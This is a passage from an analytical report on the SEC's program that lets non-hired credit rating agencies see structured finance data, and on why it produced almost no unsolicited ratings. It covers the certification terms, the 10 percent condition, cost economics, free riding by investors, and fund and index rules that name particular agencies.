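Agencies regularly used these files. During the pandemic, S&P Global used them to track loan extensions, which let borrowers postpone payments. For the four subprime auto programs that filed loan-level data, the extension rate peaked at 15.75 percent in April 2020 and fell to 3.12 percent by August. For prime loans, it fell from 5.76 percent to 0.63 percent over the same months. Investors could use such figures to judge whether missed payments fell because borrowers had recovered or only because lenders had given them more time.

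The public files offer a rough test of the SEC's belief that missing information held back unsolicited ratings. If the SEC was right, agencies should have started issuing unsolicited ratings of public auto deals once the loan data became available. In December 2017, SEC staff reported on the first months of the new filings while discussing how non-hired agencies could add to transparency. They cited articles and data reports based on the filings, but no ratings.

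That report covered only about seven months of the new filings, and the agencies' later statements to the *Journal* concerned ratings under the program, so they do not strictly rule out a rating based on public data. A hired agency also receives more than loan files, because its analysts can question the arranger. Still, the evidence from auto loans suggests that agencies with free access to loan data found it worthwhile to publish research but not unsolicited ratings.

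Even if agencies had opened the program data, they might not have written as much from it, because its use is restricted. Anyone may use the public filings for any purpose, but an agency entering an arranger's website must certify that it will do so "solely for the purpose of determining or monitoring credit ratings." Ten years after the program began, Kane was still asking whether agencies should be allowed to use the data for commentary.

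## What non-hired agencies could see and the conditions they accepted

A non-hired agency had to accept several terms, including the limit on commentary, before it could open an arranger's files. These terms were stricter than the SEC had first planned. They bear on the SEC's assumptions that outsiders could get the data and that the data would be enough for a rating.

### Who could open the files

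In June 2008 the SEC proposed giving almost everyone access to the information behind structured finance ratings. An agency could not have rated a product for an arranger unless that information was given "reasonably broad dissemination." For a private offering, investors and rating agencies would have received it on the day the seller set the price, and the general public on the first business day after the sale closed. An academic could then have tested the rating against the same loan data the agency had used.

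The proposal drew 38 letters, and most of the writers opposed it or doubted it would work, according to the SEC's re-proposal of February 2009. Many objected that the files contained proprietary information. Citigroup, Lehman Brothers and Moody's were among those who warned that arrangers would protect it by telling the agencies less. Others worried about lawsuits. Sections 11 and 12 of the Securities Act let investors sue over false statements in the material used to sell a security, and a file written for a rating analyst might count as such material once investors could read it. Rating and Investment Information, a Japanese agency, said it would have to give up part of its US registration if the rule forced it to disclose information on offshore deals.

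DBRS, the American Securitization Forum (an industry group) and the research firm CreditSights suggested letting arrangers open the files only to other NRSROs, which would accept the same duty of confidentiality as the hired agency. The SEC based its second version on this suggestion.

The SEC agreed that investors and others might benefit from seeing more, but thought this belonged in the rules on what issuers must disclose to investors. Investors did not get loan-level files until November 2016, and then only for some public offerings. The SEC also excluded rating agencies that had not registered with it. It had no power to examine them, so it could not check whether they were using the data to produce ratings. It hoped that access would give them a reason to register.

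In 2009 the SEC still estimated that about 30 agencies would register, but only ten had. There were also ten in March 2024, and by the SEC staff's count that year only six were registered to rate asset-backed securities. The program's potential readers had shrunk from the general public to a handful of firms, most of which depended on arrangers for their income. This excluded academics, who can advance their careers by showing that experts were wrong.

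In return, the remaining non-hired agencies got the data sooner. The SEC's 2008 proposal would have given them the file for a private deal only on pricing day, too late to rate the deal before investors committed their money. The adopted rule let them see each draft from the start.

### What an agency had to certify

An agency signs a new certification for each calendar year in which it wants access. It sends the original to the SEC and a copy to each arranger and hired agency whose website it wants to enter. The SEC prescribed the certification's wording in 2009.

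The agency first certifies that it will use the websites only to determine or monitor credit ratings. It does not have to make those ratings public, so an agency that sells its ratings to subscribers can use the program too.

Next, the agency promises to keep the information confidential and treat it as "material nonpublic information," the legal term for undisclosed facts that could matter to an investor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency's written policies must be designed to stop its staff from passing on such information, trading on it, or leaking a rating change before it is public. Dogwood, the fictional agency that Alder did not hire, could therefore publish a rating of AA on a layer that Birch had rated AAA, but not the loan records that had convinced it.

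This promise soon became more important to arrangers. The SEC had widened an exemption for rating agencies in Regulation FD, its selective disclosure rule, to accommodate the program. It removed that exemption in October 2010, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Eliminates Exemption for Disclosures Made to Rating Services for Monitoring* (2010). Regulation FD still allowed disclosure to anyone who expressly agreed to keep the information confidential, so arrangers could rely on that agreement instead.

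Under the third promise, the 10 percent condition, an agency that accesses the data on ten or more issued securities in a calendar year must "determine and maintain" ratings on at least 10 percent of them. Securities that the arranger never sells do not count. Maintaining a rating means monitoring it, and the certification gives no date on which the agency may stop.

Finally, the agency either reports how many securities it opened files on and how many it rated in the year just ended, or certifies that it used the program fewer than ten times that year. The SEC wanted these numbers to check whether agencies were opening the files in order to rate the securities.

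An agency that misses the target can lose access for the following year, because arrangers and hired agencies do not have to admit an agency whose certification fails to show a good record. The SEC said that an agency that used a site ten or more times in one year and stayed away the next could return in the third. An agency could also ask the SEC for relief, for instance if it had opened the files on a new kind of security and found that it lacked the skills to rate such securities. Still, an agency that used the sites freely every other year would be breaking a signed promise to the SEC, which examines it.

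Some guides for issuers misstate the condition. DFIN (2023), a vendor of software for securities deals, describes a "10 times/10% test" under which an agency may not visit any one issuer's website more than ten times a year without rating something. The condition actually applies to the total number of securities across all arrangers, with no cap on visits to a single site, and an agency owes no ratings below ten securities. The mistake is easy to make because the rule's target counts securities while its alternative statement counts "times."

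### The price of looking

Suppose Dogwood opens the data on 40 deals in 2016, each with eight rated securities. Because the same loan pool backs all eight securities in a deal, Dogwood has opened the data on 320 securities and must rate 32 of them. It could rate one security in each of 32 deals, but it would then have to analyze 32 pools. The cheapest way to comply is to rate all eight securities in each of four deals, which requires analyzing only four pools.

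Counting securities instead of deals also means that an agency can open very few deals before it has to rate any securities. Dogwood can open one eight-security deal a year without having to rate anything. If it opens a second deal of the same size, the total rises to 16 securities and it has to rate two of them.

The SEC wanted to prevent agencies from using the files for other purposes. It didn't list those purposes, but Dogwood could, for example, collect its competitors' loan tapes to improve its own models, study how Birch structures deals in order to win Birch's clients, or turn the data into a research product. Arrangers would then be paying to post files for an agency that gave investors nothing. The SEC chose 10 percent as a compromise between forcing agencies to rate deals beyond their abilities and letting them read without rating. In the February 2009 re-proposal, it had asked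 about figures from 2 to 50 percent.

DBRS argued that the condition would discourage agencies from using the websites. It proposed that agencies instead keep a record of every deal they opened, which SEC examiners could inspect. Realpoint also opposed the condition, and said that an agency that missed the target should keep its access. The SEC replied that agencies should open the files only if they intended to produce ratings, and that the condition would not deter those that did. It promised to monitor the condition's effect closely.

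The reply is incomplete because an outsider browses to find inflated ratings, and Dogwood cannot know which of the 40 deals have them until it has looked. If it finds four, the condition adds no work, because Dogwood wanted to rate four deals anyway. If it finds one, it must also rate and keep monitoring three deals whose ratings it does not dispute. The condition therefore adds more work per inflated rating found when such ratings are rare.

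DBRS's alternative would have let an agency search widely and still left evidence of misuse. But it would not have required the agency to give investors anything in exchange for the data, and the SEC considered that exchange the purpose of the program.

### Whether the files were enough to rate a deal

An agency that accepted these terms got whatever the arranger had given the hired agencies. The SEC had considered requiring a standard minimum list of information and asked commenters whether this would amount to regulating the substance of ratings, which Congress has forbidden it to do, as Kane noted in her 2020 speech. The final rule contains no such list. It mentions the characteristics of the assets and the legal structure of the deal, and the rest of the file depends on what the hired agencies asked for.

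If Dogwood's model uses the length of each borrower's employment and neither Birch nor Cedar requested it, the figure may not be in the file. Dogwood can assume the worst, but that will lower its rating, and investors won't be able to tell whether the low rating reflects weak loans or missing data. Alder will certainly tell them the missing data is the reason.

#### Time

Before the program began, several commenters predicted that non-hired agencies would get the data too late. Egan-Jones and Realpoint, two agencies paid by subscribers, asked for access before the pricing date. According to the SEC, one wanted six weeks and the other wanted two weeks. The final rule sets no minimum. Instead, the SEC relied on non-hired agencies getting every draft at the same time as the hired agency, so the non-hired agencies could do most of their work before the deal was final and publish when the hired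 agency did.

How well this works depends on how much the deal changes. Suppose Alder posts its first loan tape on March 9, posts its last on April 20, and prices the securities on May 11. Dogwood has nine weeks if it starts with the first tape, but it may have to redo its work when Alder swaps loans. If it waits for the last tape, it has three weeks. Either way, it must first notice the deal on Birch's list. If Alder cancels the sale, Dogwood's work is wasted, and rating the unissued securities does not help it meet the 10 percent condition.

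#### Questions and conversations

Dogwood's analysts cannot make Alder explain anything. The SEC expected arrangers to be forthcoming anyway, because an outside agency working from incomplete information might issue a poor rating and then have to keep changing it. That reasoning assumes the outside agency will publish a rating. If Alder doubts that anyone will, it gains nothing by helping. If it fears a low rating, it may prefer that Dogwood have too little information to publish with confidence.

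The SEC's re-proposed rule covered only written information, and the SEC said it would watch for arrangers who switched to talking to avoid posting. In the final version, it expected arrangers to put in writing some of what they had previously told analysts aloud. But it let them judge which explanations added new facts, so outsiders still cannot know what an arranger decided not to write down.

#### Work that the hired agency does itself

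The arranger posts the information it gives the hired agency, but the hired agency also gathers its own. Intralinks, which sells websites for such deals, reports in *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* (2020) that when a deal is backed by shopping centers and office buildings, the agencies need to visit properties that account for up to 65 percent of the loan balance. The program doesn't require the hired agency to share its analysts' notes, and a non-hired agency has no right to visit the buildings.

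This affects compliance as well as accuracy. Kane said that SEC examiners check whether an agency follows its own procedures, and that an agency must publish 14 items of information with each rating action, including an assessment of the quality of the information it considered. An agency whose procedures call for property visits would have to make them or explain why it rated the deal without them. Pools of thousands of car loans or home loans are less of a problem, because analysts rate them mostly from statistics in the loan tape.

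#### Data after the sale

The files for monitoring a security are probably the most usable part of the program. For a mortgage deal, they would normally include the trustee's reports, which show how many loans are 30, 60 or 90 days late, how many have defaulted, how much principal the trust has recovered and which loans the servicer has modified. An outside analyst can use these standard figures without discussing them with anyone.

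The one exception is performance data that the hired agency buys from a vendor independently of the arranger. The arranger does not have to post this data, and the SEC said that an outside agency would have to make its own contract with the vendor. The fact that vendors sold such data also suggests that the program added less than it seemed to. The data company Trepp told the SEC in 2008 that anyone could already buy the surveillance information the proposal covered. Missing data therefore cannot have been the only reason agencies did not publish unsolicited ratings of older deals.

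### Complaints about guarded conversations

The program may also have affected the hired agencies' ratings. Alder's staff know whatever they send Birch will go to Birch's competitors too, so they have a reason to send less. Banks raised this danger in 2008 when they objected to public disclosure. The SEC thought giving only NRSROs access should ease the banks' concern about proprietary information. Moody's still repeated the warning in 2009, this time about conversations between issuers and analysts.

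The precautions became routine. Ulum and Van Gorp told issuers in 2010 that they could call an agency that requested a password and ask an employee how many sites the agency had entered and what share of the deals it had rated. In 2023 DFIN was still advising issuers that agencies had different policies on recorded conference calls.

Industry groups were still objecting 15 years after the program began. In November 2025 three trade groups, including the Mortgage Bankers Association and the CRE Finance Council, asked the SEC to rescind the disclosure requirements, which they said had hurt the market for commercial mortgage securities (Ivey, 2025, *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings*). The complaint is plausible because analysts in that market depend heavily on talking to people who know the buildings, but the groups' members would also save money if the websites closed.

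The SEC answered in 2009 that written records make ratings more accurate and easier to inspect. Hired analysts may get better written records but hear less of what arrangers are unwilling to put in writing. No one appears to have measured which effect is larger. If the complaints are right, the program has made paid ratings worse without producing the unsolicited ratings meant to correct them.

### The dispute over commentary

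In February 2020, Kane asked whether agencies should be able to use the data for commentary, which reopened a choice the SEC had made in 2009. Agencies were already publishing commentary based on other sources, and Intralinks noted that some of the larger ones had criticized particular published ratings. Access to the files would let them base such criticism on the loans in the deal.

The case for allowing comments is that they can warn investors with much less work than a rating takes. Dogwood might find that many loans in Alder's pool lack recent appraisals and say so in two pages, without having to model every layer, defend a letter grade or monitor the deal for years. It could also comment on a kind of security for which it had no rating method. The SEC thought an agency should not issue a rating in that situation.

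But commentary is harder to reconcile with confidentiality. A rating reduces thousands of loan records to a few letters, while a useful comment has to tell investors what is wrong with the loans. An arranger that accepted the program because it would produce only a grade might object to reading about its missing appraisals in a competitor's newsletter. An agency could also easily browse hundreds of files for its own benefit, which the SEC wanted to prevent, and publish an occasional short note to justify it.

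Besides amending the purpose clause, the SEC would therefore have to decide which facts an agency could reveal, perhaps only totals for the pool, and whether a comment counted toward the 10 percent condition. If comments didn't count, agencies that wanted to comment on many deals would still have to rate a tenth of the securities.

The existing wording may also discourage agencies that write from public sources. If Dogwood opens Alder's files, decides not to rate the deal and later criticizes it, Alder may accuse it of using confidential data. Dogwood would then have to show that every point came from another source. An agency that expects to publish commentary on a deal is safer not opening the program's files. In 2024 SEC staff still described the certification as a way to keep out agencies that did not intend to determine or monitor ratings.

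### How far the conditions explain the missing ratings

The terms of access are probably a major reason agencies did not use the program for research. Agencies were willing to publish commentary, but the SEC barred them from using the data for it. The 10 percent condition also made it costly to search many deals for a few bad ones. The lack of site visits and conversations made commercial mortgage deals particularly hard to rate from outside.

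They do much less to explain why no one could find even a handful of unsolicited ratings. SEC staff estimate that the certification takes about two hours a year. An agency that opened one deal and rated it would have rated 100 percent of the deals it opened, well above the required 10 percent. Time pressure cannot explain the absence of ratings on securities already sold, because an agency could study years of payment records at its own pace. The public auto loan files, which required no certification and had no limit on their use, had prompted research but no reported unsolicited ratings.

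Limits on access do least to explain why agencies that lost business to rating shopping did not publish unsolicited ratings. Suppose Alder had shown its pool to Dogwood before choosing Birch and Cedar, and Dogwood had said that the senior layer needed more protection. Dogwood would not have had to browse 40 deals to find one worth disputing, because its analysts would already have studied an early version of this pool and perhaps questioned Alder's staff about it. It could have opened the file for that one deal, checked what had changed, and published the lower rating it had already reached. The SEC had designed the program for this case, and none of the conditions would have been a serious obstacle.

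## Who would pay for a rating that nobody ordered

Dogwood can have a low rating ready and still not publish it. The SEC's third premise was that an agency in this position would publish. No arranger pays for an unsolicited rating, so the agency would publish only if it expected some other gain to exceed its costs.

### The decision to publish

An agency that cares about profit should publish if:

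*subscription income + expected value of reputation and future mandates > analysis + surveillance + legal costs + expected loss of business from offended arrangers*

A mandate is an arranger's order for a rating. Subscription income means only the extra money investors pay because of an unsolicited rating. The expected loss is the chance that arrangers stop hiring the agency, multiplied by the profit it would lose if they did.

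Suppose, with invented figures, that six investment funds would each pay Dogwood an extra $1,000 a year for five years to follow its rating of Alder's deal. Dogwood also sees a 20 percent chance that the rating will bring in new work worth $200,000 in profit. A full analysis costs $80,000, monitoring costs $8,000 a year for five years, and lawyers and compliance staff cost $15,000. Alder usually hires Dogwood for one other deal a year, earning Dogwood $75,000 in profit. Dogwood sees a 40 percent chance that Alder would respond to a low rating by not hiring it for three years.

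| Illustrative figures | Dogwood starts from nothing | Dogwood has already studied the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription income | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Reputation and future mandates | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Analysis | –$80,000 | –$10,000 |
| Surveillance | –$40,000 | –$40,000 |
| Legal costs | –$15,000 | –$15,000 |
| Lost business from Alder | –$90,000 | –$90,000 |
| Result | –$155,000 | –$85,000 |

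The right-hand column is the rating shopping case, in which Alder showed Dogwood the pool before choosing Birch and Cedar. Dogwood only has to check what has changed, but it still loses money by publishing.

If Dogwood had no business with Alder to lose, the rating would lose it $65,000 if it started from nothing and earn it $5,000 if it already knew the pool. On these figures, the cost of the work is enough to deter an agency new to the deal, while an agency that lost the mandate stays silent only because it fears losing the arranger's business. Losing one of the six subscribers would erase the $5,000 gain. The 10 percent condition could also force Dogwood to rate other deals if it had opened many files.

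### What paid ratings and subscriptions bring in

Actual fees suggest how much income an agency has to replace when it issues a rating unpaid. *NRSRO Nullification* (Parsont 2012), a law review article on rating agency reform, reports that before the crisis an agency could charge $200,000 to $250,000 to rate a $350 million mortgage pool, but only about $50,000 for a municipal bond of similar size. These figures are rough, since the Senate subcommittee reported a lower maximum of $135,000 for a mortgage-backed security.

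Subscriptions bring in much less than paid ratings. In a letter to the SEC, Morningstar Credit Ratings (2011), formerly Realpoint, estimated that a one-year subscription to an agency's monitoring of a security earns 1 to 20 percent of what an initial rating earns. If a paid rating earns $200,000, each subscription brings in $2,000 to $40,000, and the agency would need 5 to 100 subscriptions to match one paid rating. If one subscription covers many deals, the agency earns even less per rating.

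On these figures, even a small risk of losing clients can outweigh the income. In its cost estimates, the SEC has assumed that an average arranger issues 20 new deals a year. If Dogwood rates two of Alder's 20 deals for $200,000 each, it earns $400,000 a year from Alder. A 10 percent chance of losing one year of that business costs Dogwood $40,000 in expected revenue, as much as the most lucrative subscription in Morningstar's range would bring in. A 0.5 percent chance is enough to offset the least lucrative subscription.

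Morningstar knew of no agency that had used the program's data to issue an unsolicited initial rating. It attributed this mainly to the cost of doing the work without adequate pay, and to a lack of interest from arrangers and investors. For commercial mortgage securities, it analyzed every loan in the pool, which it said was difficult to do for free without lowering the quality of the analysis.

Morningstar had a reason to stress the cost, since it was asking the SEC for an assignment system that would have sent agencies paid work. But as Realpoint, it had also pressed the SEC for earlier access and a right to question arrangers, so it was more interested in the program than most agencies. This makes its experience better evidence than a complaint from an agency that had opposed the program from the start.

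Legal costs were rising too. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, made it easier for investors to bring securities fraud suits against rating agencies. Parsont expected this to raise the cost of settling such suits. He also cites a letter in which DBRS said two Japanese agencies had given up their registrations for structured finance because of new regulatory costs. An agency takes on similar risks when it issues a paid rating, but it receives a fee that helps offset them.

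Commentary avoids some of this expense. Morningstar told the SEC that agencies provided it "without liability" and outside the rules that protect the integrity of ratings. Morningstar objected because a comment need not follow the agency's published rating method and may confuse investors who compare it with a rating. This difference in liability and rules also helps explain why agencies published comments more readily than ratings.

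### Investors who benefit without paying

An unsolicited rating can be worth more to investors than it costs and still lose money for the agency. If a warning about Alder's senior layer saved each of 40 funds $10,000, they would save $400,000 in total, well above the $135,000 that Dogwood would spend on analysis, monitoring and legal costs in the first version of the example. But each fund does best if the others pay for the warning and it learns the result for free, a problem economists call free riding.

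If Dogwood publishes its unsolicited rating, all 40 funds can use it and none has to pay. The program also lets Dogwood sell the rating only to subscribers, but then fewer people learn that Birch's rating may be too high. Even then, if subscribers refuse to buy the security or demand a higher interest rate, other investors may guess why. Dogwood therefore has to choose between protecting its income and doing what the SEC wanted, which was to embarrass Birch.

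The issuer-pay model avoids this problem because the arranger pays once for a rating that every buyer can use. Under the program, agencies were supposed to produce the same kind of information without the arranger's fee.

Morningstar reported that it had not found investors willing to pay for unsolicited initial ratings when the arranger typically already supplied at least two. It also thought that signing up a large group of investors, each with its own contract, could be very difficult in the short time before a deal goes to market. The data often arrived too late for an agency to sell a rating.

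This is direct evidence, from one agency, that investors would not pay. It is a well-founded inference that they refused because they could free ride, but they might also have seen little value in a third opinion.

### Where the program put its costs

The SEC's cost estimates show that the program funded the supply of data but not the ratings. In 2019 the SEC estimated the cost of letting the exemption for foreign deals expire, which would require foreign arrangers to build websites too. A sponsor without a site would need about 300 hours to set up the system and its procedures, split equally between a compliance manager and a programmer. This would cost $82,350 per sponsor, or up to $12 million for 146 sponsors, since some might already have built sites for their American deals.

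After that, arrangers would spend about $2.4 million a year keeping the data current and checking their own compliance, or about $1,360 for each of the roughly 1,775 deals that the SEC assumed would be outstanding at any time. Each year, posting the files for an expected 284 new deals would add $49,700. The agencies that maintain the lists of deals and monitor compliance would spend another $166,820.

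Arrangers would thus have borne about 94 percent of the yearly cost. The estimate did not include any payment to non-hired agencies or the cost of producing an unsolicited rating. The SEC listed more independent opinions among the possible benefits, but acknowledged in a footnote that investors would get them only if non-hired agencies used the data to issue ratings.

At the pre-crisis fees Parsont reports, the $12 million setup cost would have paid for 48 to 60 ratings of mortgage pools worth $350 million each. This comparison only illustrates scale, since the cost was mostly staff time at many separate firms, not money the SEC could have redirected. Some reformers proposed paying for second ratings, but the program relied on agencies to find their own reasons to do the work.

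### Critics who need clients

A low unsolicited rating may offend an arranger that is one of the agency's best customers, or one it hopes to win. Morningstar pointed out that there are far fewer arrangers than potential subscribers, so a single arranger can put more pressure on an agency than a single subscriber can. An arranger can give its next deal to another agency without making a threat or explaining why.

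The ratings most useful to investors are also the riskiest for the agency that issues them. If Dogwood says Alder's senior layer deserves only A, rather than agreeing that it deserves AAA, investors learn something important, but Alder may have to pay more interest or redesign the deal. Agreeing would offend nobody but tell investors little. Parsont argued that agencies would therefore try to please issuers even in unsolicited work, in the hope of future business.

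Some evidence suggests that strict agencies missed out on deals after the program began. *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform While Securities Issuers Return* (Dayen, 2013) quotes a May 2013 Bloomberg report that described a deal linked to a Manhattan skyscraper. Fitch was not rating the deal after saying that investors needed more protection, while Moody's and Kroll gave it top grades. S&P and DBRS gave top-tier ratings to $629 million of bonds from Exeter Finance, a subprime auto lender, although Moody's and Fitch said they would not have rated them that high.

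These cases resemble the right-hand column of the table, because the absent agencies already had an opinion. Their disagreement reached the press, but Moody's and Fitch both later told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had never produced an unsolicited rating under the program. The cases do not show that an arranger punished an agency for criticizing another agency's rating. Such punishment would be hard to find, since agencies have published almost no unsolicited ratings.

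A later SEC case against Morningstar shows in more detail how an agency courts issuers. InvestmentNews' *Morningstar to pay $3.5 million to settle SEC conflict-of-interest charges* reports that Morningstar's head of business development told analysts to identify possible clients and pursue them with marketing calls and offers of indicative ratings. One analyst allegedly wrote a commentary aimed at a particular issuer and sent it to that issuer to win its business, and the issuer later became a client.

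The SEC found that Morningstar had broken another part of Rule 17g-5, which bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating if an analyst who works on ratings also takes part in sales. Morningstar agreed to pay $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case does not establish that Morningstar suppressed a low rating to keep a client, but it is good evidence that an agency can use published analysis to attract firms it might otherwise criticize. When it was called Realpoint, the agency had been one of the subscriber-paid agencies that the SEC hoped would have no income from arrangers to protect.

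### Whether agencies spare one another

Agencies might also hold back from issuing unsolicited ratings because they compete with each other so often. In the first half of 2024, five agencies did nearly all the rating of US structured finance, and a typical deal had two or more raters. If an agency called Dogwood publishes a low rating on a deal that its competitor Birch rated, Birch can do the same to ten of the deals Dogwood rated. Dogwood's clients would then have trouble selling their securities and might hire another agency. Both agencies could foresee this and choose not to challenge each other's ratings, without discussing it.

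This explanation is an inference from the structure of the industry. No official inquiry appears to have documented retaliation of this kind or an understanding to avoid it. Agencies have also criticized one another in other ways. Some published commentary on competitors' ratings, and Moody's and Fitch openly disagreed with the grades on Exeter's bonds.

Agencies may still be more careful with ratings than with comments, because a lower letter grade on a named security is harder for the arranger to dismiss. But an agency that faces high costs, little income and a risk of offending arrangers already has enough reason not to publish. Mutual restraint among agencies could be another reason, but the lack of unsolicited ratings is not evidence of it.

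### The capacity of the smaller agencies

Perhaps the smaller agencies lacked the staff and skill to rate other agencies' deals. This explanation was plausible when the program began. By Parsont's figures, DBRS had 3.3 percent of outstanding structured finance ratings at the end of 2010, Morningstar had 2.8 percent and Kroll's share rounded to zero. S&P, Moody's and Fitch together had almost 94 percent.

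By the end of 2023, the big three's share had fallen to 67 percent, according to the SEC staff's annual report for 2024. DBRS, which had by then merged with Morningstar, had 23 percent and Kroll almost 10 percent. Part of DBRS's rise came from moving some ratings out of the government securities category, so shares of new deals are a better measure.

Kroll became one of the main raters of commercial mortgage securities not backed by a government housing agency. It rated 63.4 percent of the rated market by value in 2023 and 48.1 percent, or $19.7 billion, in the first half of 2024. In 2023 it rated all 26 deals that pooled loans to many different borrowers. DBRS rated 46 percent of US residential mortgage securities by value in the first half of 2024 and 94 percent of student loan securities.

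These shares somewhat overstate how much work the agencies did, because the database credits an agency with a whole deal even if it rated only one layer. The smaller agencies also remained weak in some markets. In the first half of 2024, Kroll rated less than 1 percent of collateralized loan obligations and DBRS rated none.

Both agencies remain significant. Kroll, now called KBRA, reported issuing 13,000 ratings in 2025. Bancroft (2026) reports in *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* that DBRS gained share in residential mortgage securities without government backing in the second quarter of 2026, although Fitch still led.

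In the first half of 2024, arrangers hired Kroll to rate 25 of the 59 commercial mortgage deals, so it could analyze such deals on a large scale when hired. It could have considered rating the other 34 without being hired. But a hired agency receives a fee and can question the arranger, so Kroll's market share does not show that it could have afforded to rate even a few of those 34 unpaid.

At the illustrative cost of $135,000 each, 100 unsolicited ratings would cost $13.5 million. That is less than half a percent of the $2.9 billion that Moody's rating business earned from outside customers in 2023, but about 6 percent of the $215 million earned by the Morningstar division that includes DBRS. The largest agencies could have paid for a modest number of unsolicited ratings, so a lack of reward, or the risk to their existing business, better explains why they didn't issue any than a lack of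 money does.

As the smaller agencies grew, they also had more business to lose by criticizing arrangers. In 2010 Kroll had almost no structured finance clients. By 2024 it was rating nearly half of a major market, and many of the arrangers it might have criticized were probably also its customers.

### Dissent as a way into the market

A new agency might be more willing to issue unsolicited ratings, because it has few clients to lose and needs to show investors that its judgment is better than the established firms'. If it gave a low rating to a deal that later failed, it could become well known. The SEC had wanted the program to increase competition, and Parsont accepted that unsolicited ratings could in principle help lesser-known agencies build a record for accuracy.

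Suppose Dogwood is new to the market and has no business with Alder. Starting from nothing, it would spend $135,000 and collect $30,000 from subscribers, so under the decision rule it should publish if it values the gain in reputation at more than $105,000. A firm that expects to grow quickly might value it that highly, especially if its first few ratings are the ones investors will remember.

But that gain is uncertain and slow to arrive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, wrote that a rating agency can need years to build a reputation for credible ratings. The loans behind a structured security may also take years to fail, and a cautious agency will look wrong for as long as the economy stays strong. By the time its warning proves right, it may have spent heavily on ratings that nobody bought.

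A good reputation among investors also does not guarantee that arrangers will hire an agency. Many pension plans and mutual funds have guidelines that name the agencies whose ratings they accept, and some bond indexes do the same. An investor may find Dogwood's analysis persuasive but still need a Moody's rating to buy the security. Arrangers choose which agency to hire, and a record of strictness appeals to them only if investors insist on it.

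Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by subscribers, downgraded US government debt in 2011, several weeks before S&P did. S&P's downgrade made headlines and great volatility in the stock market followed, but "almost no one paid attention" to the earlier one, according to a news report that Parsont quotes. The reward for being first was apparently small, though this is a single case and government debt is not a structured product.

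Egan-Jones and Kroll also provide a rough test of how much the fear of losing clients matters. Both were registered to rate structured products at the end of 2010, but their market shares rounded to zero, so they had almost no structured finance business to protect. Egan-Jones also did not depend on arrangers for its income. Yet Morningstar knew of no unsolicited initial rating from any agency by September 2011, and Kroll later told the *Journal* that it had never produced one under the program.

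The cost of the work and the lack of paying readers can explain why these two agencies held back in the program's first years, but the fear of losing existing clients cannot. Kroll, which later grew by getting hired to issue ratings, may also have been thinking of the arrangers it hoped to win as clients.

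## Investor demand for unsolicited ratings and their value as a threat

Suppose Dogwood accepts the loss and publishes a low rating of Alder's senior layer. The rating protects investors only if some of them then refuse the security or demand more interest. The prospect of such a rating might also help, if Birch expects to be contradicted and rates the deal more strictly. The SEC's fourth premise allowed for either effect.

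### Guidelines that name agencies

Managers who invest other people's money make most of the buying decisions in the bond market. Their guidelines usually limit risk by setting a minimum credit rating, and often specify whose ratings count. At the SEC's 2013 roundtable on credit ratings, a Morningstar representative said that about 42 percent of fixed income funds had guidelines referring to S&P, Moody's or a "major NRSRO," according to the SEC's *2017 Annual Report on NRSROs*. In their 2024 report, SEC staff said guidelines still commonly required ratings from particular agencies.

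Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2023), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, searched the investment rules in 19,304 short prospectuses that 2,642 US bond funds filed between 2010 and 2020. About 93 percent of the filings referred to ratings, even if only with a phrase such as "investment grade." About 31 percent named at least one of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and 23 percent referred to NRSROs in general.

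The 31 percent may be lower than Morningstar's figure because these prospectuses are only two or three pages long, and because Morningstar also counted the phrase "major NRSRO." Both figures are rough guides to the buyers of structured finance, since only 165 of the filings came from funds that specialize in mortgage securities and most bond funds hold no structured products.

Managers have good reason to stay within these limits. Schwab paid $119 million to settle a suit by investors who said one of its bond funds had departed from the fund's investment policies. Evergreen, another fund manager, paid $25 million in 2012 over claims that it had misled investors about a fund's exposure to mortgage securities. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner found that in funds limited to investment grade, 96 percent of the corporate bond holdings were investment grade.

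A dissenting rating may have no effect on whether a manager is within the limits. Suppose a fund may buy only securities rated AA or higher. Birch and Cedar rate Alder's senior layer AAA, and Dogwood rates it A.

| What the fund's guidelines require | Can the fund buy? |
|---|---|
| AA or higher from Birch or Cedar | Yes |
| AA or higher from at least one NRSRO | Yes |
| A middle rating of AA or higher among the three | Yes |
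| AA or higher from every NRSRO that has rated the security | No |

Dogwood's rating matters only under the last rule. Under the second, an additional rating can make a security eligible but never ineligible. A fund with that rule can therefore use an additional high rating but not an additional low one, which is the opposite of what the SEC needed.

### Index rules

Bond indices create a similar problem. An index is a list of securities that meet published criteria, and index funds buy what is on the list. In 2017 the Bloomberg Barclays U.S. Aggregate Index, which many large asset managers track, admitted only securities whose middle rating from Moody's, S&P and Fitch was investment grade. If two of the three agree, the third cannot change the middle rating. A dispute over whether a layer deserves AAA or A would not affect eligibility, since both are investment grade. The index ignored ratings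 from DBRS, Kroll and Morningstar.

A manager who doubts a security can leave it out, but an index fund that leaves out too much stops matching its index. Kroll testified to Congress in 2021 that many companies measure themselves against such indices and will not buy ineligible bonds. Kroll wanted the indices to count its ratings, so it had an interest in stressing the problem. The smaller agencies had also lobbied for changes to the Aggregate index in 2017.

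Funds' rules about which agencies' ratings they accept can't explain why the largest agencies didn't publish unsolicited ratings. If Moody's had published one, most funds that name any agency would have recognized it. Smaller agencies could also win acceptance. In 2016 and the first half of 2017, Kroll rated every US deal backed by aircraft leases. By mid-2017, only the smaller agencies had rated securities backed by assessments that homeowners pay for clean energy improvements. Asset-Backed Alert, a trade publication, reported in May 2017 that more investors were widening their guidelines.

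Acceptance was less complete in older markets. Between the start of 2015 and mid-2017, Moody's rated all 140 US commercial mortgage deals that pooled loans to many borrowers. Kroll rated 90 of them, always alongside Moody's.

### What a lower rating changes for a buyer

The International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023) describes two theories of why investors use ratings. Under the "reputational capital" theory, investors value a rating because it gives them information about risk that they could not easily get themselves. Under the "regulatory license" theory, they value it mainly because rules require it, and conventions sustain demand even where the rules have changed.

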